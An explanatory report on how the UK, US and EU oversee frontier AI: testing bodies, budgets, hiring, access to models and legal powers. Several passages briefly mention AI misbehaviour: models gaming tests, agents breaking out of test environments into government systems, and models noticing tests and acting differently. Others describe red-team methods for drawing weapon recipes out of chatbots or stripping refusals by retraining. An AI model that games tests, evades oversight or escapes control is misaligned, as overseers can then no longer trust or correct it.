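# Government oversight of frontier AI: expertise, independent advisers, the range of risks examined, and protection against capture

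## What overseeing frontier AI requires of a government

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract, though nobody designed it separately for each task. Government oversight means finding out what such models can do, deciding whether the risks are tolerable, and stepping in where they are not. Several public bodies now do parts of this work. Some are research teams with no legal powers, while one, an office of the European Commission, can order a model off the market.

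Most product regulation assumes a fairly settled product. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and measures what happens to the dummies. Its researchers publish the data, and the agency sets national safety standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, uses this example to show how little AI testing resembles car testing.

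Developers discover much of what a model can do only after they have trained it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on a huge body of examples, and nobody lists its abilities beforehand. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper for the UK's testing body, warned that abilities which weaken human control "may emerge unexpectedly", and that tests might never establish the full limits of a model. Models can also cheat by scoring well on a test in a way the testers did not intend, a problem on which the US testing centre has published research. A similar case in motor regulation is the Volkswagen software that recognised emissions tests, although engineers installed that software deliberately.

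The speed of AI development is another difficulty. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and, according to a list of recent work from NIST (the US standards agency), followed it with GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. A safety standard for cars can take years to write and still apply to most of the cars on sale when it is finished, but an assessment of an AI model may describe a version that has already been replaced by the time anyone has read it.

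Overseers also need enough expertise to check the companies' work. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so an overseer has only a handful to follow, but much of the relevant knowledge is also concentrated in those firms. The British officials observed in 2023 that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place within the leading companies, and that governments could not verify the results. Public bodies have since built their own teams, partly by hiring from the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute advertises "senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its technical staff.

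Frontier AI poses some risks that existing regulators are not well suited to handle. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, held that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, under laws such as those on data protection, competition and equality. This seems right for a tool that reads X-rays, because the medical regulator understands the harm a missed tumour can do. It works less well for a model that could help any customer break into a computer network, because that danger doesn't fall within any one sector. Regulation at the point of use also starts too late for harm that happens before a model has customers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites recent incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with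 little supervision) broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

### Four steps, and one imagined model

Whatever its legal form, oversight requires someone to obtain information about a model, interpret it, judge whether the risk is acceptable, and act on that judgement.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model called Heron in March and plans to release it six weeks later. The company's own staff find that Heron breaks into a simulated corporate network in three out of ten attempts.

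To obtain information, the government must first learn that Heron exists. It then needs the company's test results or, better, access to the model itself. If officials receive only the version meant for the public, which refuses requests to attack networks, they will measure how well the refusals hold but learn little about the model's underlying ability to carry out such attacks.

Suppose they get the fuller version. Interpreting three successes out of ten still takes people who know both AI and computer intrusion. These experts need to know whether anyone was defending the simulated network, and whether the company gave Heron the tools and time that a determined criminal would give it. When the government's testers supply better tools, Heron succeeds seven times out of ten. The testers conclude that Heron would let a moderately skilled criminal do what used to take an expert team.

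More testing won't show whether that is acceptable. Heron would also help defenders find holes in their own networks, and the country might gain a good deal from having it. Someone has to decide how much extra crime to accept in exchange for those benefits, and it is better to set that limit before the results arrive, when nobody knows which company will lose money by it.

Finally, the government must decide how to respond. It might do nothing, ask for stronger safeguards, confine Heron to vetted customers for a time, or forbid the release. Timing limits what these measures can achieve. If the developer has already published Heron's weights for anyone to download, the government can't recall them. Even a successful restriction works only for a limited time, because competitors catch up. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models (those with published weights) matched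 the hacking abilities of closed models released only four to seven months earlier.

The steps form a chain, so a failure at any of them undermines the ones that follow. If the company never mentions Heron, even excellent analysts have nothing to analyse. If the analysts accept three out of ten without checking it, a sensible threshold is applied to the wrong number. If nobody has set a threshold, the agency with the power to stop the release has no ground for using it. If no one has that power, the earlier steps produce only a well-informed warning. As a rough illustration, if each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). Perfecting one step raises that only to 51%.

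Multiplying the four steps simplifies how oversight works in practice. Later steps can also affect earlier ones. A company may be more forthcoming with an agency that could block its product, or more guarded. A warning with no power behind it can still work if the company heeds it or the public hears of it. A botched interpretation may be worse than none, since it gives official reassurance about a dangerous release. But the steps are still useful for understanding complaints about particular oversight systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and four of them correspond to the four steps: no statutory right of access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no definition of acceptable risk, and no power to stop.

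### Testers, advisers, standard-setters and regulators

Public debate tends to call every body in this field a watchdog, which hides large differences in what each may do.

A *tester* examines models and reports what it finds, which covers the first two steps, obtaining and interpreting information. An *adviser* tells decision-makers what the findings mean for them and what they might do, but does not necessarily examine models itself. Neither can require a company to do anything.

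A *standard-setter* writes down how to measure a risk, or how much of it is too much, so that the third step doesn't begin from nothing each time. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk about working at the US institute, Reich (2025) used digital watermarking to show why lawmakers need standards. A legislature can easily require that AI-made content carry a watermark, but it lacks the knowledge to design one, and doing so isn't its proper role. Until specialists agree on a technical standard, there is nothing to enforce. Standards may be voluntary or binding.

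A *regulator* applies binding rules to particular companies. It can demand information, find that a company has broken the rules, and impose consequences. It needs the other three kinds of work, whether it does them itself or relies on others.

Confusing these roles causes practical problems, because people can take a tester's report as approval that the tester never gave. Reich worried that people would come to see the American institute as a "safety certification agency" when it ran only a narrow range of tests for specific dangers. Reich also thought companies had their own reasons to welcome the tests, since they could say they were no longer grading their own homework and might gain some protection if a disaster led to lawsuits.

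Combining roles raises a different problem. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary American scheme for testing the hacking abilities of new models. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers, assess the models. This is a good objection, though it probably has more to do with secrecy than with combining the roles. The highway safety agency also writes standards and tests cars, but anyone can read the standards and the crash data. The AI scheme's threshold is secret, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)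 reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the wider framework it completed in August.

### The three main bodies

The UK **AI Security Institute (AISI)** began work on 2 November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. In February 2025 the government changed its name and the emphasis of its remit. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no legal existence apart from the government. It tests and advises. It can obtain information where companies agree to give it, and its main work is interpreting that information. The other two steps lie outside its role. The department stated at the outset that the institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and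 would not be responsible for release decisions. The government has not changed this so far. When a peer asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions, Lloyd's answer in October 2025 contained no such commitment. AISI's influence depends on who takes its advice, and it has access to the prime minister, to whom its directors wrote directly in November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

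The American body, now the **Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)**, has had three names. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The latest renaming is part of a wider change in terminology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre's present name was in use by 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

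CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, though some CAISSI officials have lately been reporting informally to the White House. It has a weak legal basis because the Biden administration created it without authorisation or funding from Congress. Reich recalled that its first budget was more or less made up of small sums left over from the rest of the department. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to establish an AI centre by statute, according to AIP's FYI in *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

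According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre mostly does testing, with some standard-setting. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and helps write guidelines and voluntary standards. One draft, open for comment until February 2027, covers how to measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives a person attempting a task. CAISSI can therefore take the first step with a company's consent, take the second, and contribute to the third, but it can't prohibit a release. It also has a duty to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

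The European **AI Office** is a regulator that the European Commission created in early 2024 within its department for digital policy. It enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, a binding law that took effect in stages from August 2024. The Act empowers the office to perform all four steps. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, judge whether the model poses a serious risk across the Union, and require the company to reduce that risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise the office. The Commission could begin to use these enforcement powers only in August 2026, so there is very little practice to judge them by. The Act's duties apply to models that companies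 place on the European market, so its authority over models that developers use only internally is less certain.

How well any of these bodies will do depends only partly on its legal powers. A government that can demand every document about Heron still has to find people who can understand them, and it matters who advises it and what else those advisers depend on. The choice of which risks to examine matters too, because a government will look for hacking or biological weapons if its remit names them but may miss a danger that the remit leaves out. At the third and fourth steps, where a judgement can cost a company billions or embarrass a minister, the outcome also depends on whose interests prevail.

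## Staff, money and computing power

In the Heron example, the model did much better once the government's testers gave it better tools, and providing such tools is much of the skill in testing. A model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software around it that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after a failure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that has costed the work of the American testing centre, points out that testers have to experiment with scaffolding to find out what a model can do at its best. Testers must also read the model's written reasoning, which can run to hundreds of pages, to work out whether it solved a problem properly, tried every possibility until one worked, or failed only because the question was faulty.

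The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how four AISI experts tried in May 2026 to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions, and it eventually produced a recipe. The same red team (a group that simulates attacks) needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

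It takes a biologist to judge whether such a recipe would work, and often one with a security clearance, since governments classify much of what they know about weapons. AISI recruits partly from the British intelligence agencies. IFP expects the American centre to build its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with departments that already have the specialists, such as Energy and Homeland Security. Requiring clearance also shrinks the pool of recruits. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, describes the developers' staff as mostly foreign nationals, and the US rarely clears people who aren't citizens.

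Classified work needs secure rooms and computers cut off from ordinary networks, and the American government has few AI chips in such facilities. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified use. The command's chief data officer knew of nothing comparable on the Defense Department's other classified networks. That year, companies were building data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of the same chips.

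How much computing power a tester must own depends on who runs the model. If the developer runs it, testers mostly pay for use. Testers need hardware under government control for open-weight models and for tests that officials want to keep from the developer. Either arrangement can be expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic will support Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of their models), according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is more than the new public money for AISI in the same package.

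A testing body also needs managers who can turn results into advice that a minister can use. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised Keir Starmer when he was prime minister, so test results could reach him quickly. IFP found American briefings infrequent and rather general. After Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in hacking ability in spring 2026, the White House hastily assembled a task force, and weeks later the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. IFP blames a lack of preparation. A bigger testing centre might have given earlier warning, but it would not by itself have got the agency access to Mythos.

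### What the three bodies have

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the budget year that ended on 30 September. NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, of which $55 million was for AI, according to a letter to congressional appropriators from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million, which includes about $5 million from a $10 million federal technology fund loan spread over two years. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. Congress is still negotiating, and the stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The America First Policy Institute puts the centre's staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees.

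AISI is several times larger. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it had £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing in total, and in October the Treasury announced another £120 million. ABC News puts CAISSI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. Reports of AISI's headcount differ. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff, while The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees nine months later. AISI probably didn't lose more than half its people in that time, so the lower figure seems to cover only technical staff.

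The European AI Office employs more than 140 people, but most of them don't work on the safety of frontier models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026) put the number at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together have 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two during 2027. These are probably the 38 additional people that McNeil (2026) mentions in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

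The EU's AI Office has grown more slowly than the Commission first suggested. It was expected to have more than 140 staff when it began work in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), but Transformer found just over 125 in autumn 2025. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

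### How the Institute for Progress reaches $84 million

IFP started from the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the commerce secretary had given the American centre, and sorted them into four groups. To estimate how many people each group would need, it talked to members of leading testing organisations and looked at staffing at bodies such as AISI. It assumed a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied this by 1.8 to cover other employment costs, giving about $350,000 per person.

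| Part of the estimate | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards, working with industry | 10.2 |
| Leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | about 32 |
| Total | up to 84 |

The $32 million is what remains after paying for the four groups of tasks. IFP allows one support worker for every six to ten technical staff and 10% for overheads. It then adds 10% of that whole staff bill for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Working backwards from these figures gives a little under $6 million for computing and about 150 people for the four groups of tasks. IFP also priced a minimal centre at $26 million. This centre could run basic tests and write baseline standards but would have little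 time for industry or foreign partners. The president's request of $27 million, which officials prepared before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, would fund roughly this minimal centre.

The cost of $350,000 per head is believable, because at that rate $10 million pays for 28 or 29 people, about as many as the centre has. IFP's assumption that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, freeing engineers for other work, looks weaker. AISI had been testing models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that takes a skilled human about 20 hours, and by spring 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it. Once all the best models pass a test, it no longer shows which is more dangerous, and somebody has to build a harder one. The 8% for computing also seems low if tests increasingly consist of long tasks for agents. Correcting either assumption would push the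 total above $84 million.

A government interested only in frontier testing could spend less than IFP estimates, because the estimate covers everything in the Action Plan that bears on readiness, including hackathons and the promotion of American standards abroad. Building and running tests, writing standards and monitoring progress account for $38.3 million of the $52 million in task costs. Testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so IFP's comparison with Britain is less helpful. It calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match AISI's share of total government spending.

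Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the bill to put the centre into law, arrived at a similar total. He told a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The bill provides $20 million. Obernolte had earlier offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported it. The America First Policy Institute asks for $50–100 million. So there is agreement across party lines that the present budget is several times too small. IFP's estimate is more useful than the others because people can check and dispute its parts.

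### Hiring against company salaries

The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at $195,200. According to the America First Policy Institute, bonuses can raise total pay to $250,600, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000. The UK's AISI pays staff below its most senior ranks up to £145,000. Transformer found in 2025 that recent job advertisements at the EU's AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with very low tax.

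At the exchange rate The New York Times used, AISI's maximum salary is about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the American pay scale. So pay can't explain much of the difference in size between AISI and CAISI. Both offer a small fraction of what the companies pay, and AISI has still attracted people who turned down packages worth millions. Having the budget to hire a hundred such people probably matters more than paying each of them another $50,000.

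Recruits may also have to give up more than salary, because officials generally have to sell shares in companies their work affects. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold those shares after joining. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026. Few recruits will have that much money at stake, but a mid-career researcher with company shares faces the same choice on a smaller scale.

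American agencies can bypass the normal hiring and pay rules in several ways. The federal personnel office has approved direct-hire authority for technical AI jobs until 2028, which lets agencies skip most of the formal ranking of candidates. "Excepted service" appointments are also exempt from the standard procedures. Special categories for senior scientists allow salaries above the ordinary ceiling, and the personnel office can approve "critical position pay" above the $250,600 limit. The America First Policy Institute concedes that direct hiring makes it easier to choose among candidates but does less to attract them.

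Governments also try to make the sacrifice temporary. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, told the July hearing that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", a phrase some AISI staff also use. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, is to bring cohorts of 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for one or two years. It drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, though expressing interest takes little effort and is weak evidence of skill in testing frontier models. Agencies pay the fellows' salaries, so the programme can help CAISI find people but doesn't give it the money to employ them.

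The US also lets outside organisations pay people who work as government staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, federally funded research centres and nonprofits can lend people to an agency and share the cost. Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, joined the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024 as roughly its fifth employee, on loan from the university and at no cost to the government. Reich says that universities and foundations can pay for people who are legally full-time federal employees, and that foreigners often find this mystifying. Reich finds it rather strange too.

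The institute was running on leftover funds, so an expert it did not have to pay was hard to refuse. But staff on loan have to work around their home employer's timetable. Reich was on sabbatical and left in January 2025 after about nine months, partly to do other work before teaching resumed. An agency that relies on such loans also gets the specialists a university or foundation is willing to pay for, who may not be the ones it would have chosen. Loans from AI companies would raise a more serious conflict of interest.

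The EU AI Office's hiring rules limit its choice of candidates, regardless of pay. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The UK's AISI can take nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and Hogarth says its founders set it up to work like a start-up inside government. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, a paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, noted that in under three months AISI had hired people with over 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies, while the AI Office had gone more than 100 days without a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser.

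Both posts were still empty in autumn 2025. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, according to Politis. The office had also attracted some strong technical people, including one from Google and one from AISI, but at least two of its staff left in 2025.

### Output and turnover

AISI has achieved the most with its funding. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it released findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. It was also the only government body outside the US that Anthropic gave the model to for safety testing. Its output therefore reflects good access as well as good staff, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

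CAISI has published research on how attackers can hijack AI agents and a comparison of leading Chinese and American models. The Action Plan recommended 15 actions for the centre, on top of six tasks from the commerce secretary. Some of these overlap, but the total is close to one task per employee, before counting requests from the intelligence agencies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that limits on staff and budget had hampered the AI Office's enforcement of the AI Act.

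There is little evidence on turnover. Reich said in March 2025 that, as far as Reich knew, most people who had joined the American institute under President Biden were still there, apart from the director and a few others who left by choice. ABC News reported further departures in November 2026 without giving a number, and the centre has no permanent director. Losing a few people matters more in a small organisation. Five specialists leaving in a year would be about one in eighteen of AISI's technical staff but a fifth of a 25-person centre, and might include everyone there who knew how to run a particular test.

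### How many models a team must test at once

Headcount means little without an idea of the workload. Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives a rough one:

items in progress = arrival rate × time each item takes

All three are long-run averages. If ten customers an hour enter a shop and each stays half an hour, the shop has five customers in it on average. The law holds whether they arrive evenly or in bunches, provided they leave as fast as they arrive over the long run.

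Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on 18 November 2026, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. If testers spent 30 days on each model, the testing window in the American executive order of June 2026, they would have about 2.4 of the company's models under test at any time (4 ÷ 49 × 30). If five companies released models at that pace, about 12 would be under test at any time.

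Suppose each model needs a team of six: two people for hacking, two for biology and chemistry, and two for the risk that the model escapes its operators' control. Testing twelve models at once would then take 72 people, not counting managers, cover for leave, or anyone to build new tests. AISI's 90 or so technical staff could just about do this if they dropped most of their research. If all their staff did nothing but test, the AI Office's safety unit could put three people on each model and CAISSI about two.

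A team that is too small falls further and further behind. If it can test six models at a time and spends 30 days on each, it finishes 1.4 a week, while the five companies release almost 2.9. After ten weeks, about 15 models are waiting, and some will already have successors. In practice, the team would skip models or test them less thoroughly.

The assumption that five companies will each keep up that pace is high, since seven busy weeks at one company may not be typical and a minor update may need only a few repeat tests. But a team sized for an average of 12 will be short of people whenever rival companies release models in the same week, which they have commercial reasons to do.

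Automated testing would reduce the time each model takes. AISI's algorithm already sends thousands of questions automatically. If software could do 20 of the 30 days' work ten times faster, each model would take 12 days, and the number under test would fall from about 12 to about five. Even faster software would help little, because the remaining ten days of human work would still keep about four models under test.

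Much of that human work is reading transcripts and deciding whether a result is genuine. AI models can do some of it, but a model that grades other models may share their weaknesses, and people would have to check a sample of its grades. AISI is studying whether models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. If they do, they could find a standard automated test easier to detect than one that a person has varied by hand. Automation also moves part of the cost from salaries to computing, so a centre that relied on it heavily could manage with fewer than 72 testers but would probably need more than the 8% that IFP sets aside for machines.

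## Access to models and company information

Government testers can examine only what the developer gives them, however many there are. At minimum, they can use the public product, which is enough to answer some questions. If officials can get a working recipe for a weapon from it, other people can too. Failing to get one is much weaker evidence that others would also fail, because a cleverer request might have worked where theirs was refused, or they may not have tried often enough.

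Testers need enough attempts to detect rare failures. If a model can complete an attack in 1% of attempts, testers who try 30 times will see no success about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74), while a criminal who tries 500 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. When a company caps testers' use of a model, or gives them access only for a weekend, their failure to find a problem is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

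Testers also need a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and run filters that scan its inputs and outputs. They can switch the filters off for a tester, and they may be able to supply a version without the refusal training. If skilled testers still can't get that version to do a dangerous task after many attempts, that is decent evidence that the model lacks the ability. Testing the model with and without safeguards shows how much protection they add and how bad things would be if somebody got past them.

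Testers with access to the weights can also train the model a little more on their own examples, which can remove refusals or bring out an ability that no written request would. This kind of testing comes closest to what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what anyone could do with published ones. But every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves, so a company may prefer to have testers do this work on its own machines, where it can watch them.

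Company documents can reveal facts that testing cannot. They can show whether the developer left a test result out of its published report, whether scores were inflated because the test questions were in the training data, and whether the testers received the same model that customers will get. However, the company writes these documents knowing who will read them, so they may be slanted in its favor.

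Models that a developer uses only internally are the hardest to oversee. A company may use a new model for its own coding and experiments well before it sells access. In that time, the model could damage the company's systems, break out of them, or help build its successor. Testing shortly before release is too late to prevent any of this, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

| What the overseer gets | What the overseer can conclude | What remains open |
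|---|---|---|
| Public product | A particular misuse is possible today | Whether failed attempts reflect inability or good safeguards |
| Version without safeguards | Roughly what the model can do, and how much the safeguards add | What further training would bring out |
| Weights, or permission to retrain the model | What a thief or a determined expert could do | What the company knows and hasn't mentioned |
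| Internal documents and test results | Whether the company's public claims match its records | Whether the records are complete |
| Models in internal use | Risks that arise before release | Models that the company hasn't disclosed |

### Agreements, requests and legal powers

AISI gets all its access by agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. They also credit its pre-release testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, so voluntary access has been useful. Companies benefit too, because they get expert testing by people with links to the intelligence agencies. But each company decides which model and version to share and for how long, and can stop sharing it.

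The American centre began in much the same way. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated versions of its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed a month later, adds a separate procedure for models that are good at hacking. National security officials build a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a pass mark, and a model that reaches the mark becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer to make the model available for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the order contains no public definition of a covered model and no criteria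 for choosing the partners. Somebody also has to run the benchmark before anyone knows whether a model is covered, so either the government needs earlier access than the 30 days suggest, or company staff with security clearances must run the tests.

The arrangement excludes open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), relaying Axios, reported in August that the review would apply only to models that their developers tightly control.

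The order describes the process as voluntary and rules out turning it into a licensing regime, but events that same month cast doubt on whether it is voluntary in practice. The Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. About two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that "this is not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that OpenAI executives said at the time that the voluntary framework did not yet exist. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its foreign customers overnight will probably treat a request from the same government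 as nearly mandatory. This gives American officials more access than the text of the order suggests, but the access depends on improvised pressure, and neither the company nor the public can predict when officials will apply it.

Of the systems compared here, only the European one gives officials a legal right to examine a model. The relevant parts of the EU AI Act fit together as a sequence:

- Article 52 obliges a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the test for "systemic risk", or once the developer knows that it will. The Act presumes such risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The AI Office can thus learn of a model before its release.
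- Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work.
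- Article 93 covers the measures that the Commission can order, up to a recall of the model.
- Article 101 provides for the fines.

A developer can be fined for refusing access under Article 92 or for answering an Article 91 request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The second ground matters for company documents because an overseer can't check every page. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

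The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, though developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not require the AI Office to test or approve a model before it goes on sale. To evaluate a model, the office must first decide that it has grounds to do so and then request access, and by then customers may have had the model for months.

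California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws that deal more with information than with access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to release a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models in internal use. Few other laws give governments information about such models, but the companies write the summaries themselves and the state has no right to test anything. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places similar duties on developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 is similar to both.

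### How AISI lost early access, and got it back

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences. It offered the model, with relaxed safeguards, only to approved organisations (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). A version with relaxed safeguards is particularly useful to testers, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did not receive it. The Financial Times reported this about a week later. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, it was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release.

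Anthropic's announcement had said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not address AISI's lack of access to the model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that others in Britain worried the US government would soon be the only one reviewing frontier AI. In the week of the Mythos launch, however, AISI did test OpenAI's new Astra model, which OpenAI rated "critical" for its hacking ability.

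On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior administration official told Politico the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the US was going first "because they're American companies" and called this the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

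The American reasoning has some merit. If a new model can find holes in government networks, the government has a reason to look for them first and fix them. It is less clear why a close ally's testers should be excluded in the meantime, particularly when AISI has several times the staff of the American centre and might find what the Americans miss. The claim that this was already policy for every new model also seems hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra that month, unless American officials had finished with Astra first.

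No public account gives the date of the request, so it is uncertain whether the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it, but Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing and that this prompted Anthropic's restriction. Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the US government is consistent with Butcher's account, as is its experience in June, when the export restrictions barred foreign users from its two best models.

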